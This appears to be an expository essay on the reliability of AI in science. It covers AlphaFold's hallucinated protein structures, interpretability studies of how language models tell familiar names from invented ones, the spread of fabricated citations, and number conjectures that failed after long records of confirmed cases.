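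Mill's side can reply that when evidence was found doesn't affect how well it supports a theory. Suppose one student fits a straight line to five readings from a spring, while another fits the same line to four and correctly predicts the fifth. Both have the same line and the same five readings, so the line is equally well supported. The successful prediction only shows that the second student did not adjust the line to fit the fifth reading. Mendeleev's method of averaging four neighbours had no adjustable numbers, so known elements were as good a test of it as undiscovered ones.

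The reply is convincing, and it also explains why some blind tests show very little. If a newly published structure is almost a copy of an old one, a program can get it right by reproducing the old one. For some of their tests, Abramson and colleagues therefore excluded any chain that shared more than 40 per cent of its sequence with one in the training data. This filter left too few cases to test in two categories, with only five groups of similar cases for small molecules chemically bonded to proteins and seven for attached sugars, so the developers reported those results without it. Even without the filter, AlphaFold 3 placed single sugars to within 2 Å only 46.1 per cent of the time, and chains of sugars 42.1 per cent.

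*The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review, warns that researchers often overlook this overlap, which inflates measures of accuracy. The same caution applies to favourable comparisons between predictions and experiments. In *Unlocking the secrets of SARS-CoV-2 nsp3*, for example, AlphaFold 2's predictions for parts of a large coronavirus protein differed from the experimental structures by less than 1 Å in all but two cases. Unless the training data contained neither these structures nor close relatives of them, this result is not evidence that AlphaFold 2 can predict new structures.

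### Physics or memory

Philosophers who believe that successful scientific theories are roughly true often argue that the theories' success would otherwise be a miracle. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) conclude in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* that if this argument is sound, it also applies to AI models. AlphaFold would then accurately represent something about how proteins fold.

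Some of the best evidence for this comes from predicting how proteins bind small molecules such as drugs. Abramson and colleagues trained a version of AlphaFold 3 on structures published up to September 2019 and tested it on 428 from 2021 or later. It placed the small molecule within 2 Å of its measured position far more often than Vina, a standard program for fitting molecules into proteins, even though Vina started from the protein's solved structure, which would not be available in real use. But the developers did not remove test proteins that resembled training ones, so memorisation may have contributed to the result.

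Other findings are hard to explain if AlphaFold has learned the physics of folding. It is less accurate on proteins with few known relatives, although the forces that fold a protein do not depend on how many of its relatives biologists have sequenced. The protein cereblon has an open shape on its own and a closed one when certain drugs bind to it, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. Sarti and Cazals cite experiments in which changing five amino acids, in ways that should make no biological difference, drastically changed AlphaFold 2's predicted structure, while its confidence often stayed about the same.

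In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) found a similar lack of response to circumstances. They ran AlphaFold 3 on 17 proteins with regions that can fold under some conditions, such as when a partner binds. They ran each protein with and without a typical partner, and classed each amino acid as ordered or disordered by its confidence score. Adding the partner left the classification unchanged for 89 per cent of amino acids.

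None of this shows that AlphaFold copied a particular structure from memory. It may have learned regularities that connect sequences to shapes without learning the forces behind them. Such regularities can support predictions about the proteins they apply to, much as facts about crystals supported Marie Curie's inference about radium chloride.

### Structure where there is none

Up to about a third of the proteins in higher organisms are intrinsically disordered, which means they move constantly between many shapes. Any single structure therefore misrepresents them. *The Disordome Paradigm* argues that more training data will not solve this problem, because a program that outputs one structure is the wrong tool for such proteins.

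AlphaFold 2 usually draws disordered regions as long, loose ribbons. AlphaFold 3's switch to diffusion made it prone to inventing compact structures there instead. Its developers greatly reduced the problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data, so that the new version would imitate the ribbons. They report that the remaining invented structures typically have very low confidence scores. *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3* includes low pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score, among the methods it tests for predicting disorder.

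An invented helix with a pLDDT of 35 is not a fabrication, because such a low confidence score is a clear warning against treating the helix as known. An invented helix with a score of 85 is a fabrication if nothing in the data favours a helix there.

Gopalan and Narayanan looked for high scores of this kind in 72 proteins from DisProt, a database of disorder found by experiment. They counted amino acids with a pLDDT above 70 as ordered and the rest as disordered. AlphaFold 3's predictions matched DisProt for 68 per cent of amino acids. Another 10 per cent were predicted to be ordered but belonged to regions that DisProt lists as disordered but able to fold in some circumstances. They called the remaining 22 per cent hallucinations.

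That figure includes both invented structure and ordered regions to which AlphaFold 3 gave low scores. It does not apply to proteins in general, because Gopalan and Narayanan chose proteins that were more than 75 per cent disordered. Still, the result is poor, since calling every amino acid disordered would have matched DisProt more than 75 per cent of the time.

Sarti and Cazals studied the older AlphaFold 2, whose predictions fill the main public database. They built a second score from the number of neighbours each amino acid has within 10 Å. A common error in AlphaFold 2's output is a helix 100 to 300 amino acids long, often with sharp bends. Standard quality checks miss these helices because each short stretch has normal geometry, but their pattern of neighbours is unusual. In about 16 per cent of 23,393 predicted human structures, at least a tenth of the amino acids had a pLDDT of 70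 or more but looked implausible by the new score. In 2 per cent of structures, at least half did.

A disagreement between two scores doesn't prove that AlphaFold is wrong, especially since Sarti and Cazals trained their score partly on helices they had already classed as implausible. They also compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with DisProt's records for 273 proteins that had no experimental structure. In the worst groups of proteins, AlphaFold 2 had given a regular structure, usually a long helix, to as many as 80 per cent of the amino acids known to be disordered.

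### Zakharova's trilemma

Zakharova presents three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

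She supports the first claim by noting that scientists rely on AlphaFold's structures as they do on experimental ones. Under the second claim, astronomers can know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they have a theory of its orbit, whereas nobody has a general theory of how proteins fold. If AlphaFold has found one, it is hidden in the network's parameters, so under the third claim it is not scientific knowledge.

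Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's high success rate isn't enough for us to know that a new prediction is correct, even if it gives us grounds for trusting one. She compares the case to a lottery. If one ticket in a million wins, a ticket holder knows that her chance is tiny, but she doesn't know that her ticket will lose. Similarly, a doctor may know how often paracetamol works without knowing that it will work for the next patient. Zakharova also imagines a "science guru" with a good record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries, and doubts that anyone would count the guru's next prediction as knowledge.

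Experimental structures are sometimes wrong too, so the possibility of error can't be what stops AlphaFold's predictions from counting as knowledge. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) offers a better explanation, which is that a source can be reliable without being safe. His example is a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. Even when it works, it could easily have failed. Pritchard argues that generative AI is an unsafe source of information in this sense, and that trusting it therefore does not lead to knowledge.

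This standard gives different results for different proteins when applied to AlphaFold. If five harmless changes to a protein's sequence would make AlphaFold predict a completely different structure, then it could easily have been wrong about that protein. A prediction that survives many such changes is safer. An outside checker can run this test without knowing the true structure, although a stable prediction may still be wrong.

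Zakharova resolves the trilemma by rejecting the third claim. She relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who treats scientific knowledge as belonging to science as a whole and not to individual minds. On his account, a result counts as scientific knowledge if it meets three conditions:

- It can be stated as a claim.
- It comes from a system with ways of filtering out falsehoods.
- Others can use it in further research or decisions.

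A textbook in a library can contain scientific knowledge even if nobody remembers what is in it. But people could still read the book, whereas nobody can read the principle in AlphaFold's parameters. Zakharova therefore goes further than Bird's examples and argues that human access is not necessary. She thinks the principle plays the required role in science because it determines which structures researchers pursue.

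Her solution assumes that AlphaFold contains a principle of protein folding, but she leaves open whether it relies on shortcuts instead. The evidence from cereblon and the altered sequences makes shortcuts a serious possibility. Scientists have tested and reviewed AlphaFold's predictions, but nobody has reviewed the supposed principle, because nobody has stated it. A shortcut that usually gave the right answer would influence research in the same way as a principle would.

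Zakharova considers a weaker version of the second claim, under which an untested prediction can also be knowledge if it is derived from enough data using methods that filter out falsehoods. She objects that this would show only that AlphaFold is reliable. But reliability may be enough to support a prediction, even if philosophers disagree about whether to call the prediction knowledge.

### Track records

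The reliabilist reply to Hume also covers processes that nobody understands, as long as they usually produce true beliefs. *Of opaque oracles* applies this idea to AlphaFold 2. Relying on an opaque program is reasonable if experiments have established that it is reliable in the relevant context and we can trust the researchers who tested it. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence* that such trust is of a new kind, because what justifies believing that scientific instruments or human experts are reliable does not apply to deep learning.

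Durán defends computational reliabilism in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*. He thinks accuracy alone is not enough and looks for three kinds of evidence that a program is reliable: sound technical construction, connections to established science, and open debate among researchers about its results.

Durán's main example is a program from 2016 that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. When its makers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so its original success was not just due to memorising noise. Durán still denies that the program justifies any belief about who is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the program used no research on them.

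AlphaFold does much better by Durán's standards, because it learned from experimental structures and biologists can compare its output with what they know about a protein. Zakharova objects that neither standard validation nor expert knowledge can establish that AlphaFold is right about a previously unknown structure. That is true of every method that draws conclusions about unobserved cases, because validation can only show how well a method did on cases that resemble the new one.

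It is hard to decide which cases those are. Suppose AlphaFold is right about 98 per cent of high-scoring structures of ordinary folded proteins but only 40 per cent of high-scoring structures of disordered ones. If 90 per cent of its high-scoring predictions concern ordinary proteins, its overall success rate is 92 per cent. That figure is correct but badly misleading for someone who studies a disordered protein. A biologist can often tell which kind of protein she has, unlike a lottery ticket holder, who cannot tell which tickets are more likely to win.

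### Rathkopf's answer to hallucination

Duede has called trusting an opaque model only because it has worked before "brute inductivism". In *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, Rathkopf (2025) agrees that a track record alone is a precarious basis for trust, since a model may fail on new kinds of cases, but argues that scientists have other grounds for trust. He accepts that generative models will always make some plausible errors. The dangerous ones, which he calls corrosive hallucinations, mislead researchers in ways that matter and occur under conditions that nobody can identify in advance. If scientists know where errors are likely, they can allow for them, which bounds the risk.

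Rathkopf thinks AlphaFold achieves this because established physics and chemistry guide its training and its confidence scores show users which parts of a structure to doubt. He contrasts these scores with a filter proposed by Sumukh Aithal and colleagues, who trained diffusion models on artificial data. In one experiment, a model trained on points in eight well-separated clusters sometimes produced points in the empty spaces between them. The filter discarded outputs that the model treated as improbable, which removed 95 per cent of the hallucinations and kept most of the legitimate outputs.

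Aithal and colleagues had made the data themselves, so they knew that every point between clusters was an error. Rathkopf objects that scientists studying nature do not have this knowledge. An output that falls between known types may be an error or a discovery, and the filter discards both. A rule that rejected everything outside the 63 elements known in 1869 would have rightly excluded coronium, which turned out not to exist, but it would also have excluded the real element germanium.

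AlphaFold can give a high confidence score to a structure unlike any in its training data. But the part of the network that estimates the score also learned from known structures, so its estimate for a new type of structure is also a generalisation. A high score is evidence of a discovery only if the scores remain accurate for structures of that type, and scientists need experiments to check that.

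Rathkopf also describes the score as a measure of agreement among repeated predictions, so that random errors show up as differences. He explains in a footnote, however, that a trained part of the network estimates the score. Gopalan and Narayanan ran each of their disordered proteins with three random seeds, five structures per seed, and the confidence scores barely changed, so looking for disagreement would not help much with such proteins.

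### Where theory is thin

Rathkopf's example of theory-guided training is a set of penalties for chemically impossible structures, such as those with overlapping atoms or bonds of the wrong length. AlphaFold 2 needed such penalties, but Abramson and colleagues removed them from AlphaFold 3's training because diffusion learns local chemistry from examples. They instead penalised some impossible features when choosing among finished structures. Even so, 4.4 per cent of the predictions in the small-molecule test contained a mirror-image error, and atoms occasionally overlapped.

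Restoring the penalties would not solve the main problem, because theory is weakest at the scale where AlphaFold invents things. Chemistry determines how long a bond can be, but no general theory tells us which shape a whole chain will take, or whether it will take one at all. Rathkopf himself notes that generative models tend to get local details right and make their mistakes on a larger scale. The long bent helices that Sarti and Cazals found are a good example.

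Rathkopf's other example is GenCast, a weather model that learned from reconstructions of past weather based on both observations and physics. It produces many forecasts from the same starting conditions, and the differences between them closely match its errors. Users can check GenCast's forecasts against new weather every day, so they would soon notice if this match broke down. By contrast, very few of AlphaFold's 200 million structures will ever be tested experimentally.

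For an ordinary folded protein with many known relatives, Rathkopf's conclusion is reasonable. The blind tests cover many similar cases, and the confidence score is informative, so a high-scoring structure is a justified generalisation even before anyone tests it. For a disordered protein, AlphaFold's own score does not put an upper limit on the risk of error. Biologists can still anticipate many errors by using a separate program that predicts disorder or by counting neighbours as Sarti and Cazals do. But these methods also depend on past experiments, and DisProt covers only a little over 3,000 proteins.

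Drug developers sometimes test a predicted structure indirectly, by using it to design molecules and trying the most promising ones in the laboratory. If a molecule designed for a particular pocket binds there in the real protein, that is evidence that AlphaFold got the pocket roughly right. It is little evidence about the rest of the protein, where a long helix in the prediction may still be fabricated.

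## Familiar and invented names: what a language model's internal states reveal

AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to every part of a structure, but a chatbot usually gives a real birthday and an invented one in the same tone. Some critics doubt that anything in the program distinguishes the two. In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater borrow a definition from Harry Frankfurt, who called speech bullshit if the speaker doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it. The three philosophers argue that a language model only produces likely text, so the same process generates its true and false sentences without regard to whether they are true. Similarly, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long complained that such systems store statistics about words and have no separate record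 of facts to check their sentences against.

The critics are right about pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting the next word of its training text whether or not that text is true. But a model may predict better if its internal state registers whether it has learned anything about the person under discussion, so only experiments can show whether it makes this distinction. Experiments would count against the critics if they showed both that the model's internal state differs, before it answers, between questions whose answers it has and hasn't learned, and that changing this state changes whether it answers. The first finding alone wouldn't be enough, because Frankfurt's bullshitter may know which of his stories he made up.

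### Features that respond to names

A language model processes each token in a sentence as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network updates. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers and there are 26 layers. A single number is usually hard to interpret because it helps to represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Some features are active only when the text concerns one recognisable thing.

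*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) uses such dictionaries in a four-step search for features that respond to whether a model recognises a name.

1. Ask the model for facts about many basketball players, films, cities and songs. Names about which it gets several facts right count as known, and names about which it fails count as unknown.
2. For each feature, take the share of unknown names that activate it and subtract the share of known names that do.
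3. Score the feature by its lowest result across the four types of name, so that a feature that works only for basketball players scores badly.
4. Add the best feature's pattern to the model's activations while it reads a question, and see whether its answer changes.

Suppose a feature activates for 90 per cent of unknown players and 10 per cent of known ones, a difference of 0.8, and the differences for films, cities and songs are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. The feature's score is the smallest of the four, 0.5. Reversing the subtraction finds features that respond to known names.

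The interventions could make a chat model refuse questions about names it knew, or invent details about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, which had only been pretrained, yet the same features affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that later training repurposed an existing distinction between known and unknown names. They also found that these features disrupt certain attention heads, parts of the network that normally copy facts about a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins.

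### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model declined to answer by default, because questions in general activated a group of "can't answer" features. A familiar name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" ones and let the model reply. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin, it replied that he plays chess.

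The refusal can also fail without any intervention, if the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous 2012 paper that other people wrote. Karpathy's name had apparently activated the "known answer" features enough to suppress the refusal, and the model then produced a title that suited an AI researcher. When the researchers weakened those features, the model declined to name a paper. On this account, the mechanism misfires because it responds to the name rather than to the particular fact the user asked for. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their tracing method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so other fabrications may have different causes.

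### Comparing repeated answers

A user who can't see a model's activations can still ask it the same question again. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday suggested that it was guessing. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, turns this idea into a number. A computer puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the simplest version of the measure is

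*H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.*

| Five answers to a question about a birthday | Sizes of the groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "3 July", "July 3rd", "the third of July", "3 July", "it is 3 July" | 5 | 0 |
| "3 July" four times, "15 June" once | 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| Five different dates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |

Grouping the answers by wording would split the first row into four groups and give an entropy of 1.33, even though all five answers mean the same thing. High entropy suggests guessing, but it is weaker evidence when a question has several right answers, such as "Name a French city."

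A wrong answer can also have low entropy. Suppose a model has learned so much about Barack Obama's career in Chicago that it gives Chicago as his birthplace all five times. The entropy is zero, just as it would be for five correct answers of "Honolulu". More repetitions would not reveal the error, because they only measure how likely the model is to give each answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the software's random numbers, and did not claim that it would catch errors a model makes consistently.

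### Errors built on real associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether examining a model's internal states helps with errors like the one about Chicago in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They asked two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. LLaMA answered 3,506 correctly.

For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to the end of the question, and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the model had relied heavily on what it had learned about the person. They called these errors associated hallucinations, and LLaMA made 1,406 of them. In the other 7,381 errors, which they called unassociated, the name had less influence.

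The paper's example of an unassociated error is that Brenda Johnston, a little-known person, was born in Portland. Its example of an associated error is that Obama was born in Chicago. The paper contrasts this with the statement that he studied in Chicago, which it treats as correct. But Obama taught in Chicago and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so strong associations may mislead people as well.

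Associated errors are more common for famous people. For the people whose Wikipedia pages get the fewest views, 5 per cent of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1 per cent were associated errors and 94 per cent were unassociated errors. For those with the most views, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 per cent. Associated errors made up about 1 per cent of all errors about obscure people and 29 per cent of errors about famous ones.

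Cheang and colleagues then tested several ways to detect LLaMA's errors. Some use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations labelled correct or wrong. The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
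|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last word of the question | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention from the last word to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| The model's probability for its answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Training the model to refuse ran into the same problem. The researchers taught LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, while still answering 1,000 that it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82 per cent of those that had led to unassociated errors. It declined only 28 per cent of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 per cent it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33 per cent of questions of that type.

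Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, and reveal little about whether its answer is true. The evidence is good for short factual questions and small models. But the best probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, which is above chance, so the activations carry some information about correctness. The boundary between the two kinds of error is also partly a convention. It is set at the average for correct answers, so many of those probably fall below it too.

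### Signals for particular facts

A model can recognise a name and still get a particular fact about it wrong. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B about 3,669 football players, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of these names, the model recalled at least one fact but failed on at least one other. They therefore looked for a signal that depends on both the name and the fact requested, such as a film's director. They trained probes on the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer.

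The probes worked well on new examples, with an AUROC of 0.90 for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Among the open Pythia models, the score was only 0.55 for the smallest, which has 70 million parameters, but between 0.84 and 0.86 for three larger ones. Small changes in the format of the questions made little difference.

The two studies labelled their examples differently, which may be why these scores seem to conflict with the poor results on associated errors. Tamoyan and colleagues labelled facts by how highly the model ranked the tokens of the right answer among all possible next tokens (roughly 256,000 for Gemma), not by grading the model's answers. A fact counted as known if more of the right answer's tokens were in the top 500 than in the bottom 30 per cent, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. The test excluded facts that met neither condition.

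Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.6 as Obama's birthplace and "Honolulu" 0.3. The study counts the fact as known because the correct answer ranks second, although the model will usually answer "Chicago". A probe that predicts "known" is correct by the study's labels but does not flag the error. The score of 0.90 is good evidence that activations distinguish facts that left some trace in the model from facts that left none, but choosing between two highly ranked answers is a different and harder task.

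### Familiar names, unreliable answers

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and accuracy on the same names in four versions of Bielik, a Polish family of language models with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each group. Each prompt asked in Polish who or what the name referred to and requested a one-sentence answer.

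One of Brzezinka's detectors needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activity in a layer is concentrated in a few artificial neurons, on the hunch that recalling something activates a compact group. If *aᵢ* is the activation of neuron *i*, the usual formula for this concentration is

*Σ aᵢ⁴ / (Σ aᵢ²)².*

If only one of four neurons is active, the result is 1. If all four are equally active, it is 1/4.

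Brzezinka separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.95 for every model and every group, using the better of this measure and a similar one. Obscure real names were just as easy to separate from famous ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The signal therefore indicates how familiar a name is to the model, and a person whose name is unfamiliar may still be real.

Familiarity also looks similar across different kinds of name. Probes trained on one kind and tested on another scored 0.92 to 0.99 on average, depending on the model. The only large drops involved cities, for which the prompt used "what is" instead of "who is". When Brzezinka gave cities and writers the same wording, probes tested on cities scored at least 0.999, so the prompt had caused much of the apparent failure to transfer.

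Accuracy depended far more on the size of the model, as the results for the 42 famous athletes show.

| Parameters | Fully correct, strict grading | Fully correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

Under strict grading, a model got an athlete fully right only if all five of its answers passed. Some answers failed only because they reached the length limit, but the small models often identified the person correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The smallest model's activations separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, although the model got none of the famous athletes fully right.

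Detecting wrong answers about famous athletes was much harder. A probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but Brzezinka treats this as suggestive because the test covered only 42 athletes and results elsewhere were inconsistent. Semantic entropy did better than the concentration measures on this task, reaching 0.87 at best, but worse at separating famous from invented names, where it scored 0.71 to 0.83. It measures whether five answers to the same question agree, whereas the concentration measures respond to the name before the model answers.

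In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people, the Bielik models refused only twice and hedged once. Their internal states differed between familiar and unfamiliar names, but this difference had almost no effect on whether they answered.

### Detecting and steering

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and tried to close it. They asked 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer onwards, a probe separated the two sets perfectly. Another detector separated common real names from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Yet the model made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things.

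To see why, they compared two directions, which are patterns that one can add to the model's activations. The detection direction separates invented things from real ones, and the refusal direction makes the model more likely to open with words such as "cannot". The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, so moving the activations along the detection direction moves them only 12 per cent as far towards refusal. For comparison, two unrelated directions made up of 2,304 numbers typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02.

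The researchers based this detection direction on cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", and adding it reduced inventions from about 70 to about 40 per cent. They built another direction from the average difference in activations between questions about invented things and questions about real ones. That direction separated the two sets of questions perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more.

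Amplifying an autoencoder feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times did not change refusals, which seems to contradict Ferrando and colleagues, possibly because this feature was in layer 22 of 26. By then the model may already have copied its information about the name to the end of the question, so it would be too late to disrupt the copying.

Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal worked better. With this change, the model refused 73 per cent of questions about obviously invented names in a separate test, and 60 per cent of those about plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It wrongly refused about one in 55 questions about real things. Galeone and colleagues warn that the angle between the two directions doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered, because they measured similarly low cosines for behaviours that are easy to steer.

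### Invented references

Most of these experiments used small models, and the leading models of late 2026 are much less prone to inventing academic references. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published claims about language models on 20 models released since mid-2024. In November, *Nature* reported that new models in this analysis almost never cited academic works that do not exist, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*.

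One of these claims came from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55 per cent of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up citations, although some other models still fabricate them. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the rate of fabricated citations for the leading models as at or approaching zero. Errors in niche subjects and invented names of software packages have also become less common, but Queen and Zou still found them.

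This drop could mean that models have learned more titles, decline to give references more often, or check references before giving them. Only declining and checking would involve telling a grounded title from an invented one.

A real reference may also fail to support the claim attached to it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test that checks separately whether a source exists and whether it backs the claim. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by several newer models, had a reference error rate of 38.6 per cent without web search and 7 per cent with it. Its content error rate fell proportionally less, from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. Search helped the model find real papers, but the model still often attributed claims to them that they did not contain.

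Fake references have become more common in published papers. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) describes an audit of 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. Papers with suspect references rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in early 2026. Two experts checked 400 of the suspect references and confirmed that 85.8 per cent were fictitious. In biomedicine, the rate of fabricated references has risen more than twelvefold since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

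Some fake references may have other causes, but Topaz thinks the wider use of language models, including older ones, probably explains the increase. The number of fakes can rise even as models improve. If ten times as many authors rely on a tool that invents references a fifth as often, the number of fakes doubles. Papers also take months to appear, so those published in early 2026 contain references generated by models from 2025 or earlier.

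### Familiarity, support and truth

The internal signals mostly track familiarity with a name or recall of something connected with it. The examples below show how these signals relate to support and truth, assuming training data that end in September 2023 and repeatedly give Honolulu as Obama's birthplace.

| Claim | Familiar name? | Supported by the training data? | True in late 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
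| Brenda Johnston was born in Portland | no | no | no |
| "Norlandia" has nine letters | no | yes | yes |
| Barack Obama was born in Chicago | yes | no | no |
| The latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo | yes | yes | no |

For arbitrary facts about an unfamiliar person, such as Brenda Johnston's birthplace, the signal is a good guide to whether an answer would be supported, and refusing when a name is unfamiliar would prevent fabrication. But refusing would be a mistake if the user asked how many letters "Norlandia" has, because a model can count them without having seen the name before. The studies of unfamiliar names mostly tested recall of memorised facts, so they provide little evidence on whether the signal would interfere with questions that don't require recall.

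Familiarity is a much poorer guide to whether a claim has support. The data favour "Honolulu" as Obama's birthplace, but a model that answers "Chicago" is also drawing on things it has learned about him, so its activations may look much like those behind a correct answer. Some detectors did better than chance on errors of this kind, and a better one may exist, especially if it can learn from answers marked as wrong.

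No internal signal can track truth in general, because facts can change after a model's training ends. For example, if a user asks a model trained only up to 2023 about the latest Olympics without mentioning Paris, its activations are the same as they would have been before the 2024 Paris Games, even though the correct answer has changed.

The evidence from names therefore refutes the strongest version of the critics' view. Some models distinguish internally between familiar and unfamiliar names, and this affects whether they answer. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that declining to answer questions about unfamiliar people doesn't amount to caring about truth, and the Bielik models show that a model can have the distinction and hardly use it. Marcus's complaint remains strong for errors like "Chicago", because the model has to check its answer mostly against the same associations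 that produced it. A web search or a biography of Obama would provide an external check.

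## Number patterns and proofs: checking a claim whatever produced it

A reader can use a biography to correct a chatbot that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, but must then trust the biographer. Some mathematical claims require no such trust, because anyone with a computer can repeat the whole check. Other conjectures have been confirmed in millions or trillions of cases without being proved, and some of those have turned out to be false.

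### Three conjectures with long records

In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya sorted whole numbers by whether they have an odd or even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three and 6 = 2 × 3 has two. Of the numbers from 1 to 8, five are in the odd group (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) and three are in the even group (1, which has no prime factors, 4 and 6). Pólya conjectured that the even group is never larger when you count from 1 up to any number from 2 onwards. This holds up to 906,150,256, but at 906,150,257 the even group is larger by one. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture fails somewhere, and Minoru Tanaka found this smallest counterexample in 1980.

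Another pattern concerns π(*x*), the number of primes up to *x*. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed as a teenager that about one in every ln *x* numbers near *x* is prime. Adding up this density gives an estimate of π(*x*) called the logarithmic integral, li(*x*), which is about 1.05 more than the integral of 1/ln *t* from 2 to *x*.

| *x* | Primes up to *x* | li(*x*) is too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 | 10 |
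| 1,000,000 | 78,498 | 130 |
| 10⁹ | 50,847,534 | 1,701 |
| 10¹² | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 |

The estimate li(*x*) has been too high in every case anyone has computed, and Jan Büthe proved that it stays too high up to 10¹⁹. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(*x*) overtakes li(*x*) infinitely often. The first crossing is currently thought to be near 1.397 × 10³¹⁶, although nobody has ruled out an earlier one.

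Bernhard Riemann showed in 1859 that the errors in such estimates depend on the zeros of the zeta function, the complex numbers *s* where ζ(*s*) = 0. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis states that every other zero has real part ½, so they all lie on one line. In 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed this for the first 12 trillion zeros above the real axis. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude.

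### What the checked cases supported

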